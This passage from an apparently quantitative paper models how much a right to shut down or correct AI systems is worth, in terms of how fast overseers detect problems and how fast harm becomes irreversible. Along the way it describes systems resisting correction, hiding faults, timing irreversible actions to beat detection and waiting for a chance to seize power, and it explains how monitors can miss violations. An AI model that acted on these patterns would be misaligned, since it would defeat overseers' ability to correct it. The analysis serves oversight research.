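With a five-day response lag, W falls to 0.635 and H rises to $62,500, so the value drops to about $33,600. The lag cuts W by 15 percent but the value by 25 percent, because the cost of mistaken shutdowns stays the same.

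If the mean detection time were 100 days, the result would be about −$1,600. The right can't be worth less than zero, because overseers can always leave it unused. The negative figure means they would do better to stop using it than to continue making two mistaken shutdowns a year.

An earlier paper, *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (Paté-Cornell, 1986), calculated the benefits of warning systems this way, from models of the signals, people's responses and the consequences. The response model includes people's memory of earlier false alerts, so M and W are not really separate. If a run of false alarms made the company's staff take ten days to act instead of five, W would fall from 0.635 to 0.537, in addition to the cost of the false alarms themselves.

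The chance that the fix works, q, should also be estimated rather than assumed to be near 1. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety case for a fictional robot maker that uses an AI coding agent. Suspending the agent stops it from writing more code but doesn't fix faulty code in robots that customers already own, so q for those robots depends on a product recall. The paper's main answer to late detection is to review code before it enters the product, which keeps most of the harm from starting while the overseers are still looking for problems. For problems that get past the review, the paper adds a quarantine, which removes everything the agent has contributed since its last clean baseline.

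### Why non-resistance and detection need each other

The formula assumes that the system does not resist correction. If it might resist, the chance of averting the loss is a × W × q, where a is the probability that the system lets the correction happen. This chance is zero if the system always resists, even with perfect detection. It is also zero whenever W is zero, even if the system never resists.

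Economists call such a pair complements, because each raises the value of the other. Raising a from 0.5 to 1 increases a × W by 0.375 when W is 0.75, but by only 0.115 when detection takes 100 days on average and W is 0.231. Work on making systems accept shutdown is therefore about three times as valuable in the first organisation as in the second. When correction is impossible, detection can still help in other ways, such as by warning the people affected or keeping the same model out of the next deployment.

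Even together, the two are worthless if there is no time between the error and the loss. Wang and colleagues describe how Apple's AI condensed BBC News alerts about a darts semi-final into a notification that a player had won the championship, before the final took place. Nobody could have intervened between the system writing the notification and delivering it. In 54 of the 60 incidents that left people no time to intervene, people either regained control only after a consequential action had begun or finished, or never regained it.

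The claim that non-resistance needs detection has one exception, because overseers could restore a clean version of the system on a schedule instead of waiting for a sign of trouble. If problems were equally likely to begin at any point in the week, and a reset every seven days removed any that had begun since the last one, W would be 0.89 without detection. Farhang and Grossklags similarly study a defender who moves periodically. Routine resets suit systems that hold little state. For a system whose work builds up from week to week, each reset also discards a week of good work, and M should include that loss.

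### Non-resistance compared with self-reporting

Self-reporting raises W by shortening the time to detection. Suppose the system accepts correction but the overseers need 100 days on average to notice a problem unaided. W is then 30/130, or 0.231. A 100-day delay is about half the average that Farhang and Grossklags found among 150 publicly recorded hacking and malware incidents with an exact discovery time. Those incidents took 198 days on average to discover, and fewer than a quarter of the victims discovered them within 20 days.

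Suppose the system also reports its own problems, with a mean delay of five days. Overseers then learn of a problem through a report or their own discovery, whichever comes first. If the two delays are independent and exponentially distributed, their hazards add up to 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21 per day, and W rises to 0.863. Almost all of that comes from the reports, which alone would give 0.857.

If half of the faulty systems never report, the overall W is the average of 0.863 and 0.231, or 0.547.

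| System | W with no response lag | W with a five-day lag |
|---|---|---|
| Does not resist, never reports | 0.231 | 0.195 |
| Does not resist, always reports | 0.863 | 0.731 |
| Does not resist, half of faulty systems never report | 0.547 | 0.463 |

The last row sets the reporting hazard to zero for half of the faulty systems. Halving the hazard for every system instead is an easy mistake, and it would give 0.767 with no lag because it treats permanently silent systems as ones that will report eventually. About 82 percent of faulty systems would have to report to match the base case of 0.75. Still, reporting by half of them is worth as much as cutting the overseers' own mean detection time from 100 days to 25.

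In the purchasing example, reliable self-reporting adds about $58,000 a year to the value of the right, and reporting by half of faulty systems adds about $29,000.

### Faults that also disable reporting

One objection is that the fault that makes a system dangerous may also stop it from reporting the problem. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found cases where this happened and cases where it did not. They trained copies of one language model on six narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, which made the models behave harmfully on other subjects too. They repeatedly asked each model whether it more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI system.

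Three of the models chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 percent of runs. The other three, trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice, chose the aligned description every time. Yet these three gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65, 97 and 92 percent of the test questions. The split happens to match the table's last row, but we cannot estimate how often real faults disable reporting from six deliberately damaged copies of one model. Choosing between two descriptions is also different from reporting a particular act. The experiment still supports modelling silence as a property of some faults rather than as a general slowness to report.

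The silent models still scored between 0.28 and 0.41 on a separate scale of self-assessed misalignment from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Overseers who tracked that score over time might have noticed a change that the direct question did not reveal.

Other evidence suggests that the accuracy of models' self-reports depends on what the overseers ask. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own conduct from abstract descriptions of a situation. Their direct self-reports had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04 on average), and they understated their harmful behaviour. Models' reports about an answer they have just given look much better. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answers with a separate account of any rules it had broken, and rewarding that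 account only for honesty. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher, since the model did not misbehave every time. If it misbehaved in half the cases, it failed to confess 8.8 percent of its misbehaviour, which would still give a W of 0.81 in the example.

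OpenAI also tested something close to the objection by training the model with a weak grader that it could fool. The model learned to cheat in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. So a fault in a system's work need not spread to its reports if developers train the two separately. Most of the failed confessions involved ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model had not recognised.

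The value of the right depends on how much of the *loss* comes from silent faults. If half of faulty systems never report but that half accounts for 90 percent of the potential loss, the effective W is 0.294, barely better than with no reports at all. Deliberate concealment would produce this pattern, because a system that hides its faults has the most reason to hide the serious ones.

A prompt and honest report may also come too late. Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a gym's waiting list while trying to book a class for its user. According to CybersecAsia, the assistant disclosed this, but when the user told it to undo the change, it replied that it could not restore the other customer's place. For the assistant and its user, the detection time and q were both almost zero, although the gym's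 staff may well have been able to repair the list.

Systems sometimes confess to faults they don't have. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. One Llama model falsely confessed on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions, and two Qwen models on 0 to 2.5 percent. If the purchasing agent reports only when asked, the overseers would have to ask about every ten days, or 36 or 37 times a year, to keep the mean delay at five days. A 20 percent false-confession rate would then produce about seven false reports a year. Shutting the agent down each time would cost $73,000, more than the $58,000 that self-reporting adds. At a 2.5 percent rate, the cost would be about $9,000. Checking each report before acting would save money but lengthen the response lag, so the overseers would have to decide how much evidence to require.

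### Inputs for the calculation

Paté-Cornell (2004), in *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, stresses that warnings help only an organisation that has channels for passing them on and can react to the true ones. A drill is the best way to find out. Barrett and colleagues propose triggering a real alarm, running the shutdown, and recording how long the agent takes to stop and whether the quarantine catches everything it should. They would also record how often the alarm goes off when nothing is wrong. Anyone who wants to calculate the value of a correction right needs to supply:

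- the event that starts the clock, and the loss that defines the point of no return
- the probability that a problem begins during the period
- the total loss from an uncorrected problem, and how much of it builds up each day before correction
- the distribution of detection times, including the share of problems that overseers would never detect
- the response lag, including the time people take to decide
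- the distribution of times to the point of no return, and any reason to think that hard-to-detect problems reach it sooner
- the chance that a timely fix works, counting copies and products that a shutdown does not reach
- the number of mistaken corrections expected in the period, and the cost of each
- for a self-reporting system, its reporting delay, its false-report rate and the share of the potential loss that comes from faults it would report

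## Which distributions make the right worthless or decisive

With exponential times, the two means are enough to calculate W. Other distributions with the same means can give a W close to 0 or close to 1, so whether a correction right is worth having can depend on the shape of the distributions.

The right can become worthless well before W reaches 0. In the purchasing example, correcting every problem before it did any harm would save $90,000 a year on average, while mistaken shutdowns cost $20,000. The right therefore pays for itself only if W is at least 0.22.

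### When the outcome is certain

W is exactly 0 when correction never comes before the point of no return, and exactly 1 when it always does. If the two times are independent, W can reach these values only when their ranges do not overlap. The ranges of exponential times always overlap, because either time can be very short or very long. Even if the average time to detection were 1/100 of the average time to irreversibility, W would be 0.990.

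Firm limits on both times can make the outcome certain. For a silently corrupted database, Railway's daily backups put N between 5 and 6 days. If a company compares its records with a trusted copy every two days, catches any corruption, and takes a day to restore the data, correction takes at most three days, so W is 1. If the company has the same right to restore its database but checks every two weeks and takes a week to restore it, correction takes between 7 and 21 days, so W is 0.

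### Two ceilings on the win probability

Overseers cannot correct a problem they never detect, so W cannot exceed the share of problems they eventually detect. W also cannot exceed the share of problems still reversible at onset, because no correction is early enough for the rest.

If overseers never detect a share p of problems, the survival function of detection levels off at p instead of falling to zero:

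S(t) = p + (1 − p) × S₀(t),

where S₀ is the survival function for the problems they do detect. *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* (2026) gives this mixture, which dates from 1952, as an example of an "improper" distribution, one that leaves a positive probability that the event never occurs. Statisticians call p the cure fraction, because in medicine the people who never have the event are often the cured ones. In detection it is the share of problems that stay hidden for good.

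The other ceiling corresponds to a lump of probability at time zero in the distribution of N. *The zero-inflated cure rate regression model* (2015) combines both features in a model of bank loans, where most customers never fall behind on their payments and some cases have a time of exactly zero. In the race, some problems are never detected and some are irreversible at time zero.

Suppose overseers never detect 20 percent of problems, 10 percent are irreversible at onset, and these two properties are independent. If the remaining problems follow the base case's exponential times, W is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.54. Instant detection of every detectable problem would raise W only to 0.72.

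The ceilings matter more as detection gets faster. In this example, halving the mean detection time from 10 days to 5 would raise W to 0.617, and halving the share of problems that overseers never detect would raise it to 0.608. If the mean were one day, W would be 0.697. Halving the mean would then add 0.011, while halving the undetected share would add 0.087.

Some problems stay hidden because every monitor measures the wrong thing. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe a coding agent whose monitors all count destructive operations but don't record what those operations target. If the agent switches from deleting in a scratch copy of the code to deleting in the main copy at the same rate, the counts stay the same. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when a violation affects nothing the monitors measure, overseers gain no information from adding more of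 the same monitors, checking more often or reducing measurement noise. To detect the coding agent's switch, overseers need a monitor that records the targets.

When monitors share a source of error, detection is slower but still possible. For example, a fault in a log affects every monitor that reads it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, if half of each monitor's error variance is shared by all of them, five monitors need about 60 percent as long as one monitor to gather the same evidence. Adding more monitors can't bring this below 50 percent.

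### Hazards in a constant ratio

For problems that overseers can detect and that are reversible at first, one result covers a large family of distributions. If the hazard of correction is always c times the hazard of irreversibility, then

W = c/(1 + c),

however the two hazards rise and fall over time.

To prove this for independent times, let S(t) be the survival function of N and f(t) its density. A survival function depends on the hazard accumulated so far, so multiplying the hazard by c raises the survival function to the power c. The survival function of C is therefore S(t)^c. The point of no return comes first if it arrives at some time t when correction has not yet happened, which has probability

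∫ f(t) × S(t)^c dt, from t = 0 to infinity.

The substitution u = S(t) turns f(t)dt into −du, and u falls from 1 to 0 as t goes from 0 to infinity. The integral becomes ∫ u^c du from 0 to 1, which is 1/(1 + c). Correction comes first in the remaining cases, so W is c/(1 + c).

Thompson and Reid (2021), in *The hazard ratio is interpretable as an odds or a probability*, give this proof for patients in a clinical trial. They note that three papers from between 2004 and 2008 had stated the result without citing one another. One of them offers doctors a way to explain a hazard ratio to patients. If treatment triples the hazard of healing, a treated patient has a 75 percent chance of healing before an untreated one. The base case has the same ratio, so its W is also 75 percent.

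Another way to understand the result is to imagine a clock that runs faster when the hazards are high. Both hazards are constant on that clock, and changing the clock does not change which event comes first. If an agent works in bursts, and both the damage and the signs of trouble appear only while it works, the bursts do not affect W. Similarly, *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) gives the same formula for two variables confined between 0 and 1 as holds for two exponential times, because taking logarithms turns one problem into the other.

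The medical result compares two randomly chosen patients, whose healing times are independent. C and N belong to the same problem, so they may be dependent. Thompson and Reid suggest that one of the earlier papers overreached by applying the result to a single patient under two alternative treatments. In the oversight race, the formula holds even when the times are dependent if a modeller measures both hazards only among problems that are still uncorrected and reversible. At every moment, correction is c times as likely as irreversibility to happen next, so overall it comes first c times as often.

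An organisation can also check whether the ratio is constant. According to *A non-parametric test for testing independence* (2021), Crowder showed in 2001 that hazards measured this way are proportional if and only if the time of the first event is independent of which event it is. In the base case, overseers win three quarters of the races, whether they end on the first day or in the fourth week. If an organisation wins 90 percent of the races that end in the first week and 40 percent of later ones, its ratio is falling.

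*How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) describes the common remedy for a ratio that changes over time, which is to divide the follow-up into periods and estimate a separate ratio for each. Suppose overseers watch a new deployment closely for a week, with a mean detection time of 10 days, and then relax so that the mean becomes 90 days. If N is exponential with a mean of 30 days, the ratio is 3 in the first week and 1/3 afterwards. About 61 percent of races end in the first week, and overseers win 75 percent of these but only 25 percent of the rest. W is therefore 0.607 × 0.75 + 0.393 × 0.25 = 0.553, well below the 0.75 they would achieve by watching closely throughout.

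The proof also requires every problem to eventually be detected or become irreversible. If some remain undetected and reversible forever, W is c/(1 + c) multiplied by the share that don't.

### Equal shapes and different speeds

The Weibull distribution is a common choice when the hazard changes over time. Its survival function is

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where the scale s stretches or compresses the times and the shape k controls the hazard. The hazard falls over time if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1.

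If C and N have the same shape k and N's scale is r times as large, correction is r times faster, and the ratio of the hazards is r^k. The constant-ratio result then gives W = r^k/(1 + r^k). The effect of a threefold difference in speed therefore depends strongly on k.

| Shape k | Hazard over time | W if detection is three times faster | W if detection is three times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 0.634 | 0.366 |
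| 1 | Constant | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Rises | 0.964 | 0.036 |

With a shape k of 3, most times fall fairly close to their average, so the faster process almost always finishes first. With a shape of 0.5, many times are very short and a few are very long, so the slower process often finishes first. As k approaches 0, W approaches one half regardless of which process is faster.

The shape also determines how much overseers gain by speeding up detection. Suppose detection and irreversibility start out equally fast, so W is 0.5. Doubling the speed of detection raises W to 0.889 if the shape is 3, but only to 0.586 if the shape is 0.5.

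Nobody has published shapes for this race, but researchers have fitted Weibull curves to how AI agents fail at tasks of different lengths. According to Zhao, one such analysis found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and near 0.37 for humans. If C and N both had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, detection three times faster would give W between 0.66 and 0.73.

As Zhao's proof about mixtures of tasks implies, a low fitted shape may reflect a mix of easy and hard cases. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, yet the fitted shape was 0.532. If N is independent of how hard a problem is to detect, the overall W depends only on the pooled distribution of detection times, so it is the same whether or not the cases are mixed. But a mix changes what overseers should do. If half of problems take 2 days to detect on average and half take 18, with a constant hazard for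 each, the overall W against the base case's N is 0.781. W is 0.938 for the easy half and 0.625 for the hard half, so overseers have much more to gain from working on the hard half.

### Why the mean detection time misleads

Suppose three organisations each take 10 days on average to detect a problem. The first always takes 10 days. The second has an exponentially distributed detection time. The third detects 90 percent of problems after one day and the rest after 91 days. The table gives W for each, assuming no response lag.

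| Point of no return | Always 10 days | Exponential | 90% at 1 day, 10% at 91 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 30 days | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| Exactly 30 days | 1 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Exactly 5 days | 0 | 0.393 | 0.900 |

The ranking of the three organisations depends on the kind of problem. The uneven detector is the best against the exponential N and the 5-day deadline, but the worst against the 30-day deadline.

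The first row follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Against an exponential N with hazard μ, a correction on day t is in time with probability e^(−μt), which is convex in t because it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. In 90 percent of cases, the problem is detected on day 1 instead of day 10, which raises the chance of success by 0.251. In the other 10 percent, it is detected on day 91, which lowers the chance by 0.668. The net gain is 0.159, which raises W from 0.717 to 0.875.

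When N is exponential, a constant detection time therefore gives the lowest W of any distribution with the same mean. Other distributions with that mean can bring W close to 1. If overseers detected 99 percent of problems immediately and the rest after 1,000 days, the mean would still be 10 days and W would be 0.99.

If the deadline is fixed, W is the share of problems that overseers correct before it. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its mean, gives a lower bound on W. If corrections take 10 days on average, at most a third can take 30 days or more, so W is at least 2/3 for a 30-day deadline. For a 5-day deadline, the mean gives no lower bound above zero.

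Real detection times for cyber incidents look more like the uneven detector's than the regular one's. Farhang and Grossklags found a mean discovery time of 198 days, but victims discovered about 72 percent of the incidents sooner than that. An exponential distribution with this mean would have 9.6 percent of discoveries within 20 days and 26 percent within 60. The actual figures were 23 and 33 percent. Assuming exponential times would therefore make W against a 20-day deadline less than half what the records show. It would also badly underestimate the tail, since the longest delay among the 150 incidents was six years, and the exponential distribution would produce a delay that long only about once in 60,000 incidents.

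Other records have a similar pattern. In the data behind *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks* (2022), organisations identified 18 percent of breaches on the day they happened, and the median time to identification was much shorter than the mean. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (2022) found two peaks in the delays and suggested that one group of events came to light almost immediately while another took much longer. Its delays include the time until public disclosure, so they overstate how long detection took. All of these records leave out undiscovered incidents, so they provide no information about the ceiling on W.

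A median can be more useful than a mean, mainly when the deadline is close to it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports a median dwell time (how long an intruder goes undetected) of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. If corrupted records took as long to detect as intruders do, a 7-day backup history would be too short in at least half of cases, regardless of the rest of the distribution.

Safety conditions based on mean delays have the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee require the average detection delay plus the reaction time to be shorter than the time an agent takes to drift past a safety limit. In their example, a monitor checks a trading agent every tenth of a second and takes about 3.5 seconds on average to detect a violation, while the agent takes 20 seconds to exceed its borrowing limit. If the monitor checked every 30 seconds, detection would take about 17 minutes, too late to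 be useful. But suppose the monitor detected 90 percent of violations almost instantly and took 35 seconds to detect the rest. The average would still be 3.5 seconds, yet the monitor would detect one violation in ten only after the agent had exceeded its limit. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge in their proof that their condition is a good approximation only when delays cluster around their mean.

### The spread of the point of no return

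Variation in N has the opposite effect. If detection time is exponential with a mean of 10 days, a problem that becomes irreversible on day t is corrected in time with probability 1 − e^(−t/10). This function is concave, since each extra day adds less than the one before, so by Jensen's inequality, variation in N around a fixed mean lowers the overseers' chance of correcting the problem in time.

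With a mean time to no return of 30 days, W is 0.950 if N is always exactly 30 days and 0.750 if N is exponential. If half of problems are irreversible at onset and the other half become irreversible after 60 days, W is 0.499, because overseers correct nearly all of the slow problems and none of the fast ones. More extreme mixtures with the same mean can bring W arbitrarily close to 0.

Attackers may produce a mixture of this kind. Mandiant observed that cyber criminals in 2025 aimed for immediate impact and deliberately made recovery harder, while espionage groups and malicious insiders tried to stay hidden for as long as possible. An average time to no return would describe neither group well.

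A guaranteed minimum delay can therefore be worth more than a longer average. In the example where half of problems become irreversible at day 0 and half at day 60, suppose a new rule moves the fast problems to day 5 and the slow ones to day 55. The mean is still 30 days, but W rises from 0.499 to 0.695. Railway guarantees a minimum delay by waiting 48 hours before deletions become final.

### Detection times with an infinite mean

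Some distributions have such long tails that their mean is infinite. The Pareto distribution is the standard example, with survival function

S(t) = (m/t)^α for t ≥ m,

where m is the shortest possible time and a smaller α makes the tail heavier. The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

Suppose detection always takes at least a day and α is 1. The chance that a problem is still undetected after t days is then 1/t. Against a 30-day deadline, overseers lose 1/30 of races, so W is 0.967, which is higher than for an exponential detection time with a mean of 10 days. Against an exponential N with a mean of 30 days, W is 0.872, nearly the same as for the uneven detector above. A detection time of exactly 31 days has an ordinary mean but loses every race against the 30-day deadline.

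Power-law tails occur in security data. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (2023) found that the time between sightings of indicators of compromise followed a power law, and fitted Pareto and Weibull distributions to it. These indicators are traces that reveal an attack, such as malicious file signatures or web domains. The gaps between sightings are not detection times, but if an organisation relies on such sightings to notice an attack, its detection times could have the same long tail.

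The mean still matters when harm builds up as long as a problem remains undetected. If a fault cost $5,000 a day with no upper limit, the Pareto detection time would make the expected cost infinite, even though overseers caught 97 percent of faults within a month. Very long delays also make it harder to learn from one deployment to the next.

### Can monitoring prevent an irreversible event?

Nagaraj and Lee reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about irreversible events such as sending a payment or deleting a production database. They call the moment when such an action takes effect the commit, and model it as arriving at random with a hazard Λ. Over a period T, the probability of a commit is

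1 − e^(−ΛT).

They prove that this probability is the same under every runtime policy, meaning any rule for monitoring the agent and intervening while it runs. The number of monitors, their sensitivity, how often they check and the overseers' power make no difference. If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the probability over a year is 11.3 percent with the best monitoring or with none. Only prevention, such as removing the agent's permission to take the action, can reduce the probability. Halving the hazard would lower it to 5.8 percent.

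The result follows directly from an assumption that Nagaraj and Lee call commit exogeneity. Under this assumption, the commit takes no time, its hazard depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and nothing the overseers do at runtime changes that hazard. They also ran simulations in which the probability barely changed between policies. These simulations illustrate the theorem but do not support the assumption, because they drew the commit time independently of the policy.

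Nagaraj and Lee argue that halting the agent helps only if overseers do it before the commit. A controller that learns of the commit only when it happens will be too late, however fast it reacts. This is why trading firms block oversized orders before they reach the exchange instead of looking for them afterwards.

The reply is convincing for a monitor that watches only for the commit. But overseers may halt an agent earlier for some other reason, and a halted agent cannot commit anything. In the base case, the point of no return arrives with a constant hazard of 1/30 per day, like Nagaraj and Lee's commit. Without correction, 63 percent of problems would become irreversible within 30 days. Overseers detect problems at a rate of 1/10 per day and stop them, which reduces that share to 24.5 percent. Similarly, in Bouke's model, a monitor that can end the run before the agent escapes lowers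 the long-run chance of escape.

The value of the right depends mainly on whether an irreversible event gives any warning. Nagaraj and Lee's main result assumes that the hazard of such an event is the same whether or not the agent is misbehaving, so detecting misbehaviour doesn't help predict when one will occur. They also consider a hazard that rises during misbehaviour, in which case the guaranteed minimum risk depends on the lowest hazard. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a day in normal operation and 10 percent a day during misbehaviour. Over 30 days, the risk is 3 percent for an agent that always behaves normally and 95 percent for one that misbehaves throughout. Overseers who quickly ended any misbehaviour could keep the risk near 3 percent, but the theorem excludes this by assuming that they cannot influence whether the agent misbehaves.

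The assumption is also hard to reconcile with some of the model's interventions. Nagaraj and Lee let overseers revoke an agent's permissions at runtime. Revoking the permission to delete a database changes which actions are available, and they say the hazard depends on which actions are available.

They acknowledge that the assumption fails if the commit takes time. A settlement period or a staged deletion gives overseers time to intervene, and the longer they have, the more the problem resembles a reversible one. They classify such delays as prevention because someone has to build them in beforehand. Still, a delay is useful only if someone notices the pending action, so its value depends mostly on monitoring, although monitoring cannot replace it. With a 48-hour hold on deletions and an exponential detection time, W is 0.18 if the mean detection time is 10 days and 0.86 if it is one day.

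Checks before an action can also affect the event directly. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), an AI supervisor watches another agent work in a simulated back office. The agent pauses before every action that cannot be undone, and the supervisor either allows the action or replaces it with another. The supervisor can intervene only once per run and is penalised for interrupting an agent that would have succeeded. The outcome depends on the supervisor's judgement instead of its speed. If a supervisor that could intervene any number of times blocked 80 percent of harmful commits, a hazard of 1 percent a month would fall to 0.2 percent, and the yearly risk from 11.3 to 2.4 percent.

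*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that agents performing irreversible actions need such checks, including confirmation prompts before high-impact actions. To keep the checks from becoming a bottleneck, it proposes suspending only the parts of the agent's work that depend on the action under review. Overseers would then have less reason to drop the checks to save time.

Nagaraj and Lee's theorem holds for an event that comes without warning, takes no time and passes through no checkpoint. Such an event is irreversible at onset, so it belongs to the share of problems where W is 0. For reversible problems, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring is decisive.

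### From shape to verdict

In the table, the right counts as worthless when W is below 0.22, the break-even point in the purchasing example, and as decisive when W is at least 0.95. Rows with a single number for W assume independent times.

| Shape of the two times | W | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The slowest correction is faster than the earliest point of no return | 1 | Decisive |
| The fastest correction is slower than the latest point of no return | 0 | Worthless |
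| Overseers never detect half of problems, or half are irreversible at onset | At most 0.5 | Never decisive, however fast detection becomes |
| Hazards in a constant ratio c | c/(1 + c) | Decisive if c is at least 19, worthless if c is below about 0.29 |
| Both times cluster near their averages (Weibull, k = 3), detection three times faster | 0.964 | Decisive |
| Both times cluster near their averages (Weibull, k = 3), detection three times slower | 0.036 | Worthless |
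| Both times vary widely (Weibull, k = 0.5), detection three times faster or slower | 0.634 or 0.366 | Useful but unreliable |
| Detection usually takes a day but sometimes three months, 5-day deadline | 0.900 | Valuable, despite a mean of 10 days |
| Detection time has an infinite mean (Pareto, α = 1, at least one day), 30-day deadline | 0.967 | Decisive |
| Exponential detection with a mean of 10 days, half of problems irreversible at onset and half after 60 days | 0.499 | Decisive for the slow half, worthless for the rest |
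| Irreversible event with no warning, delay or checkpoint | 0 | Worthless, so only prevention helps |

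## When detection and irreversibility influence each other

Most of the win probabilities calculated so far assume that the two times are independent, but in practice they are often connected. Rapid damage may attract attention, and a system that can do lasting harm quickly may also be hard to monitor. W can then be well above or below the calculated figure.

### Three sources of dependence

A problem often becomes easier to detect as its damage grows. Overseers may miss an agent that corrupts ten records but not one that corrupts ten million. Faster damage therefore makes both detection and the point of no return come sooner. A similar pattern occurs in machine maintenance. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) explains that a maintenance crew usually knows something about a machine's condition and services it to avoid a failure. The time of servicing therefore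 depends on when the machine would have failed.

Whether this helps overseers depends on how much damage it takes to reveal the problem. Suppose damage grows at a steady rate that differs from problem to problem. Overseers notice the problem when damage reaches a certain level, and the problem becomes irreversible at three times that level. Detection then always takes a third as long as irreversibility, so W is 1, even if the detection time and the irreversibility time each have the same distribution as in the base case. If the problem became irreversible before the damage was noticeable, W would be 0.

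A single trait of the system can also shift the two times in opposite directions. A more capable system may need less time to do lasting damage, while its work is harder for overseers to follow. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that detection is getting harder for the most advanced systems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

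In the earlier mix, half of problems take 2 days on average to detect and half take 18. Suppose also that half become irreversible after 6 days on average and half after 54, so the overall means are still 10 days to detection and 30 to irreversibility. To show how much such links matter, the table gives W for three ways of matching the halves, assuming that the times are exponential and independent within each kind of problem.

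| Which problems are hard to detect | W |
|---|---|
| The ones that become irreversible slowly | 0.750 |
| Either kind equally often | 0.679 |
| The ones that become irreversible quickly | 0.607 |

Detection time and the time of irreversibility each have the same overall distribution in all three rows. In the last row, W is 0.964 for the easy half of problems and 0.25 for the hard half, barely above the 0.22 at which the purchasing company's right pays for itself. If more capable systems raised the share of hard problems from 50 to 80 percent, the overall W would fall to 0.393.

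Overseers have some influence over which row applies to them. If they moved their fastest checks to the problems that become irreversible quickest, they could raise W from 0.607 to 0.750 without detecting problems any faster on average.

Deliberate timing is the most dangerous source of dependence. A system that intends to do something irreversible may try to do it just before overseers detect the problem, which always lowers W. If systems could do this reliably in a fifth of problems, detection would come too late in all of those, and the base case's W would fall from 0.75 to 0.60. To time its action this way, a system has to predict when detection will come. A system that can't predict this can still act early every time, but that shortens N without making it depend on D.

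*Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* (Johnston, 2026) discusses AI systems that behave well almost all the time while waiting for a chance to gain power with little risk of detection. Johnston argues that the waiting is itself misbehaviour, which good enough monitoring would recognise. In the race between detection and irreversibility, this moves the onset of the problem back to the day the system begins looking for a chance, so overseers have the whole waiting period to detect it. Johnston also expects that as long as most AI systems cooperate, the people and systems searching for weaknesses on the overseers' behalf will have far more resources and will probably find a dangerous strategy first. Johnston calls this argument plausible but not airtight. It helps overseers little if they can observe only what a system does, because a waiting system may do nothing unusual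 until it tries to gain power.

### Bounds on the win probability

An organisation that knows the distribution of each time, but not how they are linked, can still put limits on W. Let F_D(t) be the share of problems that overseers detect by day t, in time or not, and let F_N(t) be the share that become irreversible by day t. Any problem that overseers detect by day t and that becomes irreversible only later is a win. These wins are scarcest when every problem that is irreversible by day t is also among those detected by day t. Even then, a share F_D(t) − F_N(t) of all problems is left over as wins. This is true for every t, so the best lower bound comes from the day on which the difference is largest:

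W ≥ the largest value of F_D(t) − F_N(t).

The upper bound follows in the same way from certain losses. A problem that becomes irreversible by day t and that overseers detect only later is a loss, and at least F_N(t) − F_D(t) of problems must be of this kind. So

W ≤ 1 − the largest value of F_N(t) − F_D(t).

In the base case, F_D(t) − F_N(t) equals e^(−t/30) − e^(−t/10), which is largest at t = 15 ln 3, or about 16.5 days. By then, overseers have detected 80.8 percent of problems and 42.3 percent of problems have become irreversible, so overseers must detect at least 38.5 percent before they become irreversible. F_N(t) is never larger than F_D(t), so the upper bound on W is 1. W can therefore be anything from 0.385 to 1, compared with 0.75 under independence.

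Both extremes are possible. W is 1 when detection always takes a third as long as irreversibility. For W to be 0.385, the overseers' quickest detections must be of the problems that are slowest to become irreversible. They detect 38.5 percent of problems within five days, but these would all have taken more than four weeks to become irreversible. Every other problem becomes irreversible before they detect it.

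A fixed five-day response lag moves the range to 0.300–0.846, compared with 0.635 under independence. The upper limit equals the earlier ceiling for instant detection with the same lag.

The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov posed the problem behind these bounds for the sum of two random quantities. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2024) reports that Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in 1982. Medical statisticians now use the bounds to study how much a treatment helps individual patients. A trial shows how some patients fare with the treatment and others without it, but nobody can observe the same patient both ways. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (2014) derives the bounds much as above, by using the two separate distributions to limit the probability of certain combinations of outcomes.

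Zhang and Richardson also correct errors in later work about distributions with jumps, which matter for anyone who uses scheduled checks. Suppose overseers always detect a problem on day 7 and the last clean backup always expires on day 7. The formulas above then allow any W from 0 to 1, although the answer depends only on whether a tie counts as a win or a loss. If ties count as losses, the upper bound should use the share of problems detected strictly before day t instead of F_D(t), which gives the correct answer of 0.

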